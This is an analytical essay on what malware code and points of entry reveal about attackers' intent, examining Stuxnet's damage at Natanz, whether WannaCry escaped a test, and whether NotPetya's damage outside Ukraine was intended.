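Albright and colleagues used IAEA inspection reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Eleven of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 centrifuges, had been disconnected by the end of January 2010. IR-1 centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to 10 percent a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak, so 1,000 in a few months was well above the usual rate. They also considered whether a bad batch of centrifuges was the cause, but could not see why it would have taken so long to fail.

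Some writers found a more exact match in the number 984. Zetter notes that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by that amount between June and November 2009. Langner had focused on the same number in December 2010, when he read that about six cascades had been damaged and bet that all of them were connected to one infected S7-417.

The figure of 984 is weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors counted whole cascades and any fall they recorded would be a multiple of 164. It means only that six fewer cascades were enriching, and those cascades may not have broken. In November 2009 the idle ones were still under vacuum, and centrifuges under vacuum usually keep spinning. The S7-417 payload was also disabled in the version released that June, so Langner's bet could be right only if the older version was still active. Zetter says nobody knows which version caused the drop.

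Other evidence suggests the effect was modest. Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", though he had reason to play down the damage. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010. A draft report by the institute, quoted in Daily Alert, said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

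At the end of 2010, Langner (2010) expected the true number to be well above 984 and thought the next inspection would make it clear. Three years later, he called the outcome at the plant "unclear". Nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, and he accepted that something else could in theory have caused the 2009 problems.

### Did the attackers mind being found?

Langner thinks they minded less as time went on. The later versions exploited several unknown flaws in Windows and carried stolen security certificates, which made them far more conspicuous to antivirus researchers than version 0.5 had been. During an attack they suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, which an experienced engineer would sooner or later have noticed. He adds that staff should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop. (They may not have slowed that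 much. Albright and colleagues calculated that in the time available the motors might lose less than 200 Hz, under a fifth of their speed.)

The attackers still tried to hide the worm. According to Symantec, they stole the certificates to avoid suspicion, and any engineer who inspected the controller's program from an infected computer saw a clean copy. Symantec also says the worm replayed normal speed readings to the operators' screens. Langner disputes this, saying that only the earlier payload replayed recorded readings and that in the later attack the screens kept displaying old values. On either account, the operators would have seen normal speeds.

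Langner also suggests that the attackers' wider aims changed between 2008 and 2009, as they realised that they were testing a new kind of weapon and this came to matter more to them than delaying Iran. Discovery would then have been useful because it would show the world what the United States could do. He presents much of this as speculation. He thinks it "a stretch" to say that the attackers wanted to be found, and says nobody knows whether they meant the operation to end as it did.

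Langner cites as supporting evidence that American officials later seemed eager to boast about Stuxnet to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. But people can take pride in a secret operation after its exposure without having wanted it exposed. If the attackers had lost their direct route into Natanz, as Langner suggests, they needed a worm that spread more aggressively, which raised the risk of discovery.

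Langner's account of changing priorities also depends on the order of the two attacks, which analysts struggled to determine from the code. In December 2010 Langner compared the two payloads to two assassins firing from different angles. He thought at the time that the simple attack on rotor speed had come first and the complex one later. Only the recovery of version 0.5 showed that the attackers had started with the complex one.

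## Was WannaCry released on purpose?

On Friday 12 May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding $300 or $600 in bitcoin to unlock them. Security researchers had needed months to work out what Stuxnet's payload did, but WannaCry's ransom message made its purpose obvious. They disagreed, however, about whether its operators had meant to release it that day.

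### The outbreak

Like Stuxnet, WannaCry searched the local network for other computers. It also tried random internet addresses, so it could reach other networks without anyone carrying a laptop or USB stick to them. When an address responded, the worm tried the neighbouring ones. It got in using EternalBlue, code that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to exploit a flaw in Windows and that an anonymous group had leaked in April. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, so the worm could infect only computers that didn't have it installed.

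The usual estimate of 200,000 computers probably comes from the data of Kryptos Logic, a security company whose analysis, *WannaCry* (2017), calls that number conservative. The company thought the worm had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand computers and later infected another 2 to 3 million without encrypting anything. A month later, its chief executive gave a US congressional hearing a higher estimate for the first few hours, 1 to 2 million (Neino, 2017, *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*). These figures are rough because the company extrapolated them from internet traffic, in which one address can stand for many computers.

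In Britain, the worm hit the National Health Service (NHS) especially hard. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, covers England, where 236 NHS trusts run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but were still disrupted, many because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at over 19,000. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

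The auditors say that the NHS was not the specific target. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, which is enough to explain the infections.

### How Marcus Hutchins stopped it

Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a website with a long, random-looking domain name. If the site responded, the copy shut down without encrypting files or spreading. Initially, no site responded, because nobody had registered the name.

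Marcus Hutchins, a researcher in Britain who worked for Kryptos Logic, described what happened next on his blog in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He got a copy of the worm from a friend, saw it look up the unregistered domain name and registered the name himself. He did not know that this would stop the worm. Infected computers often contact such domains, and he had registered several thousand of them in the past year to track infections.

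That evening a colleague told Hutchins, wrongly, that registering the domain name had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files. Then he saw that another researcher, Darien Huss, had posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine and nothing happened. He blocked its connection to the site and ran it again, and it encrypted the machine's files.

The worm had been spreading for about six hours when he registered the name. It locked out 34 trusts, 29 of them in two regions of England. NHS England believes so many were there because the worm reached those regions early in the day.

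### The case for an escape

That June, Jake Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, argued that WannaCry had escaped from a test. An escape would have needed only one unpatched test machine connected to the internet. In Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, he calls the worm "version 0.0" and says he is "100 percent sure" that its makers never intended to release it in that state. His main evidence is two flaws, one in how victims paid and the other in the check that Hutchins triggered.

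Ransomware operators usually give each victim a separate bitcoin address so they know who has paid and whose files to unlock. Nearly all of WannaCry's victims saw one of the same three addresses. Within days of the outbreak, an analyst at Recorded Future, a company that tracks cybercriminals, thought this must have been a targeted attack that went wrong, because criminals planning a large attack would have set up more addresses. The analyst is quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*.

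Symantec found a different explanation, a bug that stopped WannaCry from creating a separate address for each victim as its programmers had intended. According to SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake*, Symantec also reported that the attackers soon released a corrected version, which it took as a sign that they mainly wanted money. The bug suggests that the attackers had tested the worm very little, which would fit an accidental release, but people in a hurry also skip tests. If Symantec is right about the corrected version, the attackers released at least that one on purpose.

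Researchers at McAfee, another security company, were puzzled that programmers who handled encryption keys so competently had included no way to identify a victim. CircleID's *Major Flaw in WannaCry Raises Questions* (2017) quotes their suggestion that the errors might have been deliberate, to make the campaign look amateur. The researchers had no direct evidence for this, and a bug is a simpler explanation.

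The attackers might also not have cared whether anyone paid. A White House official said in December 2017 that they had wanted havoc and that the money was a side benefit. *The Bankrupt Attribution of WannaCry* (2017), a blog post by emptywheel, objects that he assumed the attackers had intended what happened, and never explained why one of the poorest countries on earth would pass up the money.

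The attackers' later behaviour supports the objection because it shows that they cared about payment, though they may have wanted chaos as well. They could still unlock a victim's files by hand, and some victims who sent them proof of payment got their files back. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* mentions reports that others only had to claim that they had paid. About 330 victims paid more than $140,000 in total. In a comment on Schneier's *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (2017), the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev pointed out that nobody had touched this money, which he thought more typical of a frightened individual than of a state. But Motherboard's *Hackers Behind WannaCry Cashed Out Bitcoin While No One Was Watching* reported that someone emptied all three accounts at the start of August.

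### Was it a kill switch?

Williams thought it made sense for a worm's makers to include a kill switch. But he would have expected a finished kill switch to require some cryptographic proof from the website, so that an outsider could not trigger it just by registering the domain name.

Hutchins doubts that the check was intended as a kill switch. Analysts often run malware in a sandbox, a sealed environment that imitates the internet and may answer requests even for sites that do not exist. Malware can therefore detect a sandbox by contacting an unregistered site, and shut down if it gets an answer. Necurs, an older piece of malware, did this with five random names at a time. WannaCry used a single fixed name, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach the site behaved as if it were in a sandbox. Secureworks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* also suggests that the check was meant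 to detect sandboxes.

This explanation fits the events better. If the worm had escaped and its makers had a kill switch, they could have registered the name during those six hours. They may not have noticed the outbreak in time, or may have feared leaving a trace, but it is simpler to suppose that they never thought of the check as a way to stop the worm. Sandbox detection is also useful mainly once strangers have a copy to analyse, which suggests that the makers were preparing WannaCry for release, though perhaps at a later date.

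(Copies that checked for other names soon appeared. One name included "lmao", which the researcher Matthieu Suiche, writing as msuiche, in *WannaCry*, read as a taunt and a hint that the attackers wanted political mayhem. Kryptos Logic thought it more likely that someone with basic skills had edited the original worm, so the joke is poor evidence of what the original makers wanted.)

A less skilled team might have made both mistakes without the malware having escaped by accident. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, listed this as one of three explanations. The others were loss of control during testing and hackers moonlighting for their own profit. It called it highly unlikely that the campaign had gone exactly as planned. McAfee's findings about the encryption keys are some evidence against a team of beginners, but a competent team in a hurry could have made the same mistakes.

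### Three days in May

The attackers seem to have worked fast. The best evidence is in Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Prosecutors filed it in June 2018 and made it public that September, according to TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in WannaCry, Sony attacks*.

On 9 May 2017 a security company called RiskSense published its own reconstruction of EternalBlue so that companies could test their defences. Analysts at BAE Systems later found that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of it. If so, they finished the worm within three days of its publication. Someone using a North Korean internet address visited the blog of a RiskSense researcher on 23 and 26 April, and again on 10, 11 and 12 May.

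The attackers had reason to hurry because the number of computers open to attack was falling. Owners were installing Microsoft's patch, and another criminal group was already using the same flaw to spread cryptocurrency-mining software, which also blocked the route WannaCry needed.

But the dates fit an escape just as well. Three days after getting hold of new code, programmers might well be testing it.

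### The earlier versions

WannaCry's makers had already used the same ransomware in attacks that were certainly deliberate.

| Version | First known attack | How it spread | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 February 2017 | Attackers broke into a network, stole passwords and copied it to other computers there | One organisation |
| 1 | 27 March 2017 | As in February | At least five organisations |
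| 2 | 12 May 2017 | By itself, using EternalBlue | Hundreds of thousands of computers |

Shields argues that the same people wrote all three versions of WannaCry. The versions encrypt files in nearly the same way and contain similar passwords, and FBI staff found no sign that the source code of the first two was public before May. Someone spent 156 minutes editing the ransom note for version 1 but only four minutes on the note for version 2, which suggests they reused the old text. The attackers also laundered the payments for versions 1 and 2 through some of the same currency exchanges.

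So by May, the attackers had been using the payload to extort money for three months. Williams's "version 0.0" can apply only to the propagation routine, which was new. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* reports no pattern among the March and April victims, who came from various industries and places. The attackers seem to have wanted money from anyone they could reach, and a worm would let them reach far more people.

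Symantec also found that the first version used only a small number of bitcoin accounts. The attackers had only a handful of victims, so they could work out who had paid by exchanging messages with them. This weakens the argument from the three addresses, since the group had used few accounts in attacks it plainly meant to carry out.

In one of the spring attacks, the group copied the ransomware onto a computer under a file name that would keep it from running, and changed the name only when the group was ready to run it. Symantec thinks this was a precaution against starting it too early. The group might also have been careful with a worm, but renaming a file would not have contained one. Williams suspected that North Korean hackers had little experience with fast-spreading worms. They did have some experience with worms in general. Shields shows that the same group had been using one called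 Brambul to collect stolen passwords since at least 2015.

### Lazarus, North Korea and the release

In public debate, people often treated evidence about who wrote WannaCry as evidence that North Korea had ordered it and released it on purpose.

There is strong evidence that WannaCry was written by the hackers researchers call Lazarus, who disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. On 15 May 2017 Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, pointed out that the February version of WannaCry shared code with Lazarus malware. The code disguised the malware's messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic, and both programs used the same list of 75 encryption methods to do so.

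Kryptos Logic replied that an outsider could have studied the Lazarus code and rewritten it. Symantec then found three other Lazarus tools on the network of the first known victim, and a control server that both Lazarus and the spring attackers had used. These findings are harder to explain if the attacker was an imitator. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told Motherboard that the source code of the earlier WannaCry was circulating on underground forums. If so, someone else could have added the worm. The FBI searched for a public copy and found none, which counts against Liska's claim.

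Whether the group was acting on state orders is less certain. In a January 2018 blog post that malware.news republished, security researcher Robert Graham argued that hackers with ties to North Korea are not necessarily carrying out its orders. In his view, North Korea has hardly any hackers of its own and supports groups abroad, whose members have day jobs and sometimes act independently or even against its interests.

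Shields partly answers this by alleging that Park was a North Korean government employee who worked for a front company linked to one of the state's hacking organisations, and by tracing much of the group's activity to North Korean internet addresses. This makes it less likely that independent foreign hackers were responsible. But his evidence on WannaCry consists of shared code, servers, accounts and payments, none of which would reveal whether a superior had approved the attack. He also had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. In an internal assessment from June 2017, described in the Concord Monitor's *NSA links cyberattack to Pyongyang* (2017), the NSA linked the worm to North Korea's main spy agency with only "moderate confidence".

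Some analysts doubted North Korea's involvement because of where the worm did the most damage. SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Does Not Fit North Korea's Style, Interests* quotes the security firm Cybereason as noting that North Korea's allies, China and Russia, were among the countries hit hardest, while the United States, Japan and South Korea suffered little damage. But WannaCry tried addresses at random, so the pattern of damage mostly reflects where computers lacked the patch. At most, it suggests that no government had thought carefully about the consequences before the release.

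The evidence that the group meant to release the worm on 12 May is the weakest of all. Graham is sure that WannaCry was an accident, but he means something different by "accident" than Williams does. He thinks people may launch worms on purpose but can never predict the effects. This is true of individual victims, since nobody could have known which hospitals the worm would reach. But it is not true of the general result, because someone who deliberately releases ransomware that tries random addresses is hoping to lock strangers' computers.

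If WannaCry was released on purpose, its makers intended to lock the computers. They probably also accepted that hospitals might have to cancel appointments, because it was already publicly known that ransomware could disrupt hospitals. One English trust had cancelled 2,800 appointments after an attack in October 2016. If the worm escaped from a test, both effects were accidental, even if its makers were planning to do something similar a week later.

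A hurried but deliberate release seems somewhat more likely than an escape. Both explain the bugs equally well, but a deliberate release fits better with the group's earlier attacks and the corrected version that Symantec reported. The location of the first infection might settle the question. If the first infected machine was one the group used for testing, Williams is probably right that the worm escaped, but if it belonged to a company the group had broken into, the release was more likely deliberate. Secureworks could not establish how the worm was first delivered.

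## Was NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine an accident?

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, a worm began destroying data on computers in Ukraine, and within two days it had spread to more than 60 other countries. Researchers first took it for Petya, an older ransomware program, and called it NotPetya when they realised it was new. ESET, a Slovak security company, linked it to a group that had been attacking Ukrainian organisations since December 2016. Several governments have since identified the group, often called Sandworm, as part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denies involvement.

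If those governments are right, the operators had an obvious reason to attack Ukraine, but it is less clear why their worm also hit a Danish shipping line, an American drug company and Russia's largest oil producer.

### A poisoned tax program

NotPetya first entered networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program from a small family-run firm in Kyiv. It was one of only two programs approved for companies that worked with the Ukrainian government, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, and about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it. Foreign companies with offices in the country used it too.

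The attackers broke into the firm's network and hid a backdoor, code that let them control a computer remotely, in three of the program's updates. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) dates these updates to 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's update server every two minutes for instructions, so its traffic looked like a routine check for updates.

*The MeDoc Connection*, by the Cisco Talos researchers who examined the MeDoc servers, reconstructs the day of the attack. Shortly after noon in Kyiv, the attackers used an administrator's stolen password to redirect the update server's traffic to a machine they controlled. Computers with the backdoor then received NotPetya. The attackers restored the server's settings just over three hours later, and Talos saw no new organisations infected outside that period.

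Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread by itself, stealing passwords from each infected computer and using them to log in to others through ordinary Windows administration tools. It also used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit on computers that lacked Microsoft's patch. The stolen passwords made it more dangerous than WannaCry within a company because they also worked on patched computers. At Oschadbank, a large Ukrainian bank, the worm obtained an administrator's password and disabled about 90 percent of the computers.

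### A wiper posing as ransomware

Victims saw a demand for $300 in bitcoin, much like WannaCry's, but paying could not restore their files. Cisco Talos (2017) found that the payload overwrote the part of the disk that a computer needs to start, without saving a copy. The attackers gave a single email address for proof of payment, which the provider soon shut down, and they collected only about $10,000. Kaspersky found that the attackers could not have decrypted the files anyway. NotPetya was therefore a wiper, malware that destroys data beyond recovery, disguised as ransomware.

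In the first days, some investigators suspected that the destruction was a cover for something else. Fortune's *Police Suggest Petya Ransomware Attack Was a Distraction* (2017) quotes the head of ISSP, a Kyiv security firm, who noticed that some computers had stayed online at almost every infected organisation and wondered what the attackers had left on them. But a wiper is a poor way to hide new spying software, since it gives every victim a reason to rebuild its network. Talos points out that by using the M.E.Doc backdoor so visibly, the attackers also lost their existing ability to run code at most Ukrainian businesses.

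The timing suggests that the attackers wanted to disrupt Ukraine, since the attack came the day before Constitution Day, a national holiday. According to Andy Greenberg, a journalist at *Wired* who wrote a book about Sandworm, NotPetya hit 22 banks, six power companies, two airports and four hospitals in Kyiv alone. He told the podcast Darknet Diaries that a health ministry administrator could not pay for the metro that evening because the card system was down, and had to try several cash machines before he found one that worked.

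### How Maersk lost its network

The Danish shipping company Maersk had nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Greenberg knows of only one Maersk computer that ran M.E.Doc, in an office in Odesa.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) uses public sources to trace what happened next. On 22 June a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the poisoned update. On 26 June an administrator logged in to that server. Windows kept the passwords of people who had logged in to a computer in its memory, so the administrator's password was there for the worm to find the next day. With it, the worm could log in wherever the administrator could. It spread through Maersk's networks in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide in little more than an hour. (The laboratory writes that NotPetya itself lay dormant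 from 22 June. Talos's logs suggest that only the backdoor arrived then, and that the worm followed on the 27th.)

Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Seventeen of its port terminals had trouble with cranes or entry gates, and lorries queued for miles outside some of them. Ships arrived with cargo that nobody could identify, because the records were on computers that no longer worked.

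Maersk also nearly lost the means to rebuild its network. It had more than a hundred domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what, and each served as a backup for the others. The worm wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and the staff there had no British visas, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues from London, who carried it to the recovery centre in England. Maersk restored its global applications after 13 days, but other systems took weeks.

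Maersk's own choices made the damage worse. Its security chief says in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* that the company had considered its ships and ports critical, but not its computer networks, and had protected the networks only minimally. A company that kept its Ukrainian office on a separate network might have lost only that office's computers. The attackers chose how to get in, but the damage depended partly on how each victim had connected its computers.

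### What it cost

Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million in its annual report, as quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2019, its former technology chief put the loss at $350 million. Recovery accounted for only $30 million of that, so most of it was presumably lost business, although Fortune (2018) describes the cost as money spent on replacing computers and servers.

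Merck, the American drug company, lost up to $670 million, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, but later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. FedEx put the cost to its European subsidiary, TNT Express, at about $400 million.

The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion but has not published a calculation, so nobody outside the government can check what the figure includes. The losses at Maersk, Merck and FedEx add up to about $2.2 billion, roughly a fifth of the total, even if Merck's insurance claim is counted in full. Greenberg notes that the best-known victims came to light only because public companies had to report the damage to shareholders. Other companies may account for much of the rest, but the estimate is a rough official judgement rather than a sum of known losses.

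It is also unclear how much of the financial loss occurred in Ukraine. Two days after the attack, the head of a Kyiv security company guessed that the damage there was in the millions of dollars, "perhaps tens of millions", though it was surely too early to know. But large foreign companies had much more revenue to lose, so the share of costs abroad was probably far higher than the share of infections abroad.

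### Three explanations

Jake Williams, who thought WannaCry had escaped from a test, told Darknet Diaries that he did not think the Russians anticipated how much damage NotPetya would do outside Ukraine. He said security researchers had not anticipated it either. ESET's researchers took a similar view at the time. In a passage quoted on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, they said the outbreak was directed at businesses in Ukraine but the attackers had "apparently" underestimated it. If Williams and ESET are right, most of the damage abroad was accidental.

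Others think the attackers accepted the spillover. Robert M. Lee, head of the security company Dragos, had studied the earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. He said whoever was behind NotPetya was unconcerned about the collateral damage, much of it inside Russia, and called this highly unusual for a state (Satter, Olsen and Bajak, 2017, *Global cyberattack seems intent on havoc, not extortion*).

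A third possibility is that the attackers meant to harm foreign companies as punishment for doing business in Ukraine. Marcy Wheeler suggested this within days of the attack in emptywheel's *Nyetya*, comparing it to a "digital sanctions regime". She noted that the malware was compiled on 18 June, four days after the US Senate passed new sanctions on Russia. Ukraine had announced its own sanctions in May, which covered a Russian competitor of M.E.Doc. Wheeler described all this as speculation, and the dates give it only limited support. The first poisoned update went out on 14 April, so the attackers were already preparing to use M.E.Doc before either set of sanctions.

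Talos wrote that the targets were Ukraine and "those organizations that chose to conduct business with Ukraine". Talos inferred this from the entry point, which shows whom the attackers could reach but not why they wanted to.

### Into Ukraine and out again

NotPetya spread from M.E.Doc, Ukrainian tax software that was an excellent choice for an attacker who wanted to disrupt Ukraine's economy. Someone who wanted to damage as many computers as possible worldwide would be very unlikely to start there. But M.E.Doc also suited an attacker who wanted to punish foreign companies, because those doing business in Ukraine had to deal with its tax system too. Kaspersky found a second source of infection, a hacked news site in the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, though Talos later traced every installation to M.E.Doc.

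NotPetya's propagation routine was narrower than WannaCry's. It searched only for computers visible from inside the network it had infected, not for random internet addresses. In *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, Minárik writes that this was "probably to make it more targeted". NotPetya's creators had the EternalBlue exploit and had just watched WannaCry use it to spread across the internet, so they could presumably have done the same.

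NotPetya didn't probe random addresses, which is the best evidence that the attackers wanted to limit its spread. But they may have avoided random probing because it attracts attention, or because they already had a way into most Ukrainian companies and didn't need it.

A worm that spreads only within company networks can still leave a country, because some of those networks cross borders. Maersk's internal network connected Odesa to Copenhagen, Los Angeles and Mumbai. Some companies that didn't have M.E.Doc were infected through virtual private networks that connected them to infected partners, and Langner thinks Stuxnet spread between distant offices in much the same way. The head of Germany's federal cyber security agency said that in every German case his agency knew of, the company's Ukrainian subsidiary had been infected first.

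The security companies ESET and Kaspersky both found most NotPetya infections in Ukraine. Ukraine accounted for 75 percent of ESET's detections, while Kaspersky's early figures were about 60 percent in Ukraine and 30 percent in Russia. Each company could see only its own customers' computers, and Kaspersky, as a Russian company, probably had an unusually large number in Russia.

The attackers almost certainly knew that M.E.Doc's users included foreign companies. They had spent more than two months inside its update system and knew Ukraine well enough to choose that software, so they would have expected some of those companies' offices to lose their computers. They seem to have at least accepted that damage. But to foresee that Maersk would lose 49,000 computers around the world, and not just a server in Odesa, they would have had to know or guess that large companies gave a single administrator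 access to so many computers and put so few barriers between their offices' networks.

An earlier attempt may have wrongly reassured the attackers. On 18 May they used the M.E.Doc backdoor to distribute different ransomware, which infected few computers. ESET attributes this to a clean M.E.Doc update released the day before, which the attackers had not expected and which removed the backdoor from most users' computers. If so, the attackers knew why the attempt had failed, and they could learn little from it about how far a worm would spread from the same starting point.

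Jack Rhysider, the host of Darknet Diaries, also repeats a rumour he says he heard "from a few places", that Maersk had discussed a ransom with the hackers and that they said they had not expected the malware to spread so far so quickly. He names no source. It is unclear how the two sides would have talked, because the email address in the ransom note was blocked almost immediately. Even if they did talk, the attackers were pretending to be criminals and might have lied about what they had expected.

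### Victims in Russia

Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, was among the first companies to report an infection. Sources told Reuters that computers at the state gas company Gazprom were infected too, and Greenberg also lists the steelmaker Evraz and a medical company. Because the malware hit Russian companies, some researchers doubted that Russia was responsible, and Russia made the same argument when it denied the attack.

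The Russian victims fit the view that the worm spread further than its operators intended, since a Russian military unit would not normally choose to damage Rosneft, its own country's biggest taxpayer. They also fit Lee's view that the operators were indifferent, but only if that indifference extended to Russian state companies. Russian companies had long-standing ties with Ukraine, so an attack on everyone who used Ukrainian tax software was bound to put some of them at risk. The operators could have accepted a few infections at Russian firms without expecting damage at Rosneft.

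Even if NotPetya was meant to punish foreigners and make them leave Ukraine, the damage in Russia was a side effect, because the attacker would have gained nothing towards that goal by hurting Rosneft, a Russian oil company.

A detail in the code makes the attackers look especially careless about damage in Russia. If NotPetya found Kaspersky's antivirus program running, it wiped part of the disk in addition to its usual damage. Wheeler asked why Russia would single out the customers of a Russian company. She considered that Kaspersky might be popular in Ukraine, but it had Russian customers as well, and checking for the program would not distinguish between the two countries.

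### The company numbers

Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a registration number. ESET found that the M.E.Doc backdoor collected these numbers, along with email passwords and other settings, and sent them to the attackers. If an accounting firm kept the books of several clients, a copy of the backdoor there would collect all of their numbers.

ESET concluded that the attackers could identify exactly which organisation each infected computer belonged to and then decide what to do to it. Talos confirmed that the backdoor sent the organisation's identification number each time it requested instructions. On 27 June, the attackers' server could therefore have identified each company before replying, and sent NotPetya to a Ukrainian ministry but not to Maersk.

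This finding weakens the idea that the attackers had no practical way to spare foreign companies. They had a list of potential victims and a separate connection to each, so they could at least have left out the Ukrainian branches of the best-known multinationals. That would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented much of the damage abroad, though not the infections that spread from a Ukrainian company to a foreign partner.

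ESET showed that the attackers could have chosen victims by company number, but not that they considered doing so. They had been collecting data since at least the spring, perhaps for spying, which the backdoor suited well. The people who planned the wiper may never have looked at the list of numbers. Careful operators would have looked, so the attackers' failure to use it suggests indifference more than ignorance.

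The number of Ukrainian victims also suggests that punishing foreign companies was not the main purpose. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine, and attackers who mostly wanted to hurt foreign companies could have targeted only those. The attackers might still have welcomed the foreign losses as a warning to others. After the attack, Talos advised companies to treat software and systems in Ukraine with extra caution, which is close to the effect Wheeler had in mind. But nobody has produced evidence that the attackers planned this effect, and the ransom demand mentioned neither Ukraine nor Russia, which makes it less likely that they meant the attack as a warning.

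### Schouwenberg's argument

In an essay for Vice, Roel Schouwenberg, who had studied Stuxnet at Kaspersky, disputed the popular story that NotPetya got out of control. He thinks people believed it mainly because the group's earlier attacks had hit only Ukraine. In his view, the attackers were highly skilled, knew Ukraine well and had been inside the accounting firm's systems for some time, so they must have known they would hit foreign organisations. He sees no evidence that they tried to confine the attack to Ukrainian ones.

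He also thinks the story obscured a possibility that deserved more attention, that NotPetya was a show of force or a kind of economic sanction on companies and countries that did business in Ukraine. He does not claim to have proved this. He writes that motive and intent are impossible to prove conclusively without deep access to the organisation responsible, which for the GRU would mean seeing the mission plan.

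Schouwenberg is right that the attackers must have expected some foreign victims, but he goes too far in saying that nothing suggests they tried to confine the worm. It did not search the internet for victims, which is some evidence that they tried, though this restriction might have had another purpose.

The evidence is also incomplete. Talos found that, on the evening of the attack, someone wiped the server that answered the backdoor's requests. That server could have held instructions to spare particular companies, so analysts cannot rule out that the attackers had a list of exceptions, although any such list did not protect Maersk.

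Schouwenberg's standard of proof is a problem too. A mission plan might state that the aim was to disrupt Ukraine and not mention Denmark, which would leave open whether the attackers had foreseen and accepted the damage there. Without a plan, people can still judge some explanations more likely than others, as Schouwenberg himself does. He suspects that the attackers included EternalBlue to embarrass the NSA, because the worm spread mostly through stolen passwords and the press coverage that followed suited Russia. He calls it "highly unlikely" that this was happenstance. But EternalBlue could also reach unpatched computers for which the worm had no password, so the favorable coverage is only weak evidence that the attackers planned it.

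The most likely account combines the first two explanations. The attackers aimed at Ukraine, expected foreign companies there to suffer and did not care enough to spare them, but probably underestimated how much damage the worm would do in those companies' global networks. They also left themselves no way to limit the damage. Talos found nothing in NotPetya that would let the attackers contact a copy after its release. Maersk's systems were down by about 1:20 p.m. Kyiv time. The attackers kept sending out the worm for roughly two more hours, but stopping at 1:20 would not have helped Maersk.

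### The wipers of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people expected another NotPetya. Attackers used several new wipers against Ukrainian organisations around that time, but Microsoft and ESET found them more narrowly confined than NotPetya. In June 2022, Microsoft reported that Russia had been careful to keep its destructive malware within particular networks in Ukraine.

The attackers' greater care in 2022 does not show that NotPetya spread further than its operators intended. Operators who had been surprised by the damage in 2017 would have taken more care the next time, but so might operators who had accepted the damage or even meant to punish foreign companies, because the risks had changed. By 2022, Western governments had publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, imposed sanctions and charged six GRU officers. Russia was also fighting a full-scale war and had reason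 not to give NATO countries a further grievance.

The later wipers show that Russian operators could attack Ukraine without taking down companies around the world, but not that the same operators knew how to do so in 2017 or would have made the effort. The change also wasn't steady. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp describe NotPetya as the first in a series of Sandworm operations that targeted Ukraine and had large effects on third parties. If the damage to Maersk shocked the group, it seems to have taken some time to change how it operated.

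## What can code and its point of entry prove about intent?

Schouwenberg thought that only the GRU's mission plan could prove what NotPetya was for. Investigators almost never see such a plan, so they work from the code, its point of entry and what the operators did afterwards. They can ask how likely each of these would be if the damage was an accident, an accepted side effect or the aim. A feature that is equally likely in all three cases is not evidence of intent, even if it looks odd.

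Anyone inferring intent from malware also has to consider each effect separately, because intent can differ between them. Stuxnet's operators aimed to damage centrifuges and probably accepted infections at other companies.

### What a careful attacker needs to know

One way to judge operators is to compare what they did with what hitting only their target would have required. Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin worked out those requirements in a 2017 paper on limiting the undesired effects of cyber weapons. They call a weapon "targetable" if attackers can direct it at targets they have explicitly chosen and if doing so causes little significant harm to anything else.

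The three authors think cyber weapons can meet both conditions, but only if the attackers know a great deal about the target. The weapon has to identify the right computer, so someone must find out beforehand what sets that computer apart, ideally the serial numbers of its parts. Avoiding harm to others is harder, because the attackers also need to know what else depends on the target. If a foreign ministry's mail server also handles the health ministry's mail, an attack that cuts off the diplomats also cuts off the health officials.

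A narrowly targeted weapon is therefore good evidence of its makers' intent, since nobody collects that much information by chance. A broad weapon is much weaker evidence, because its makers may have wanted to hit everyone, not cared whom they hit, or not known enough to be precise.

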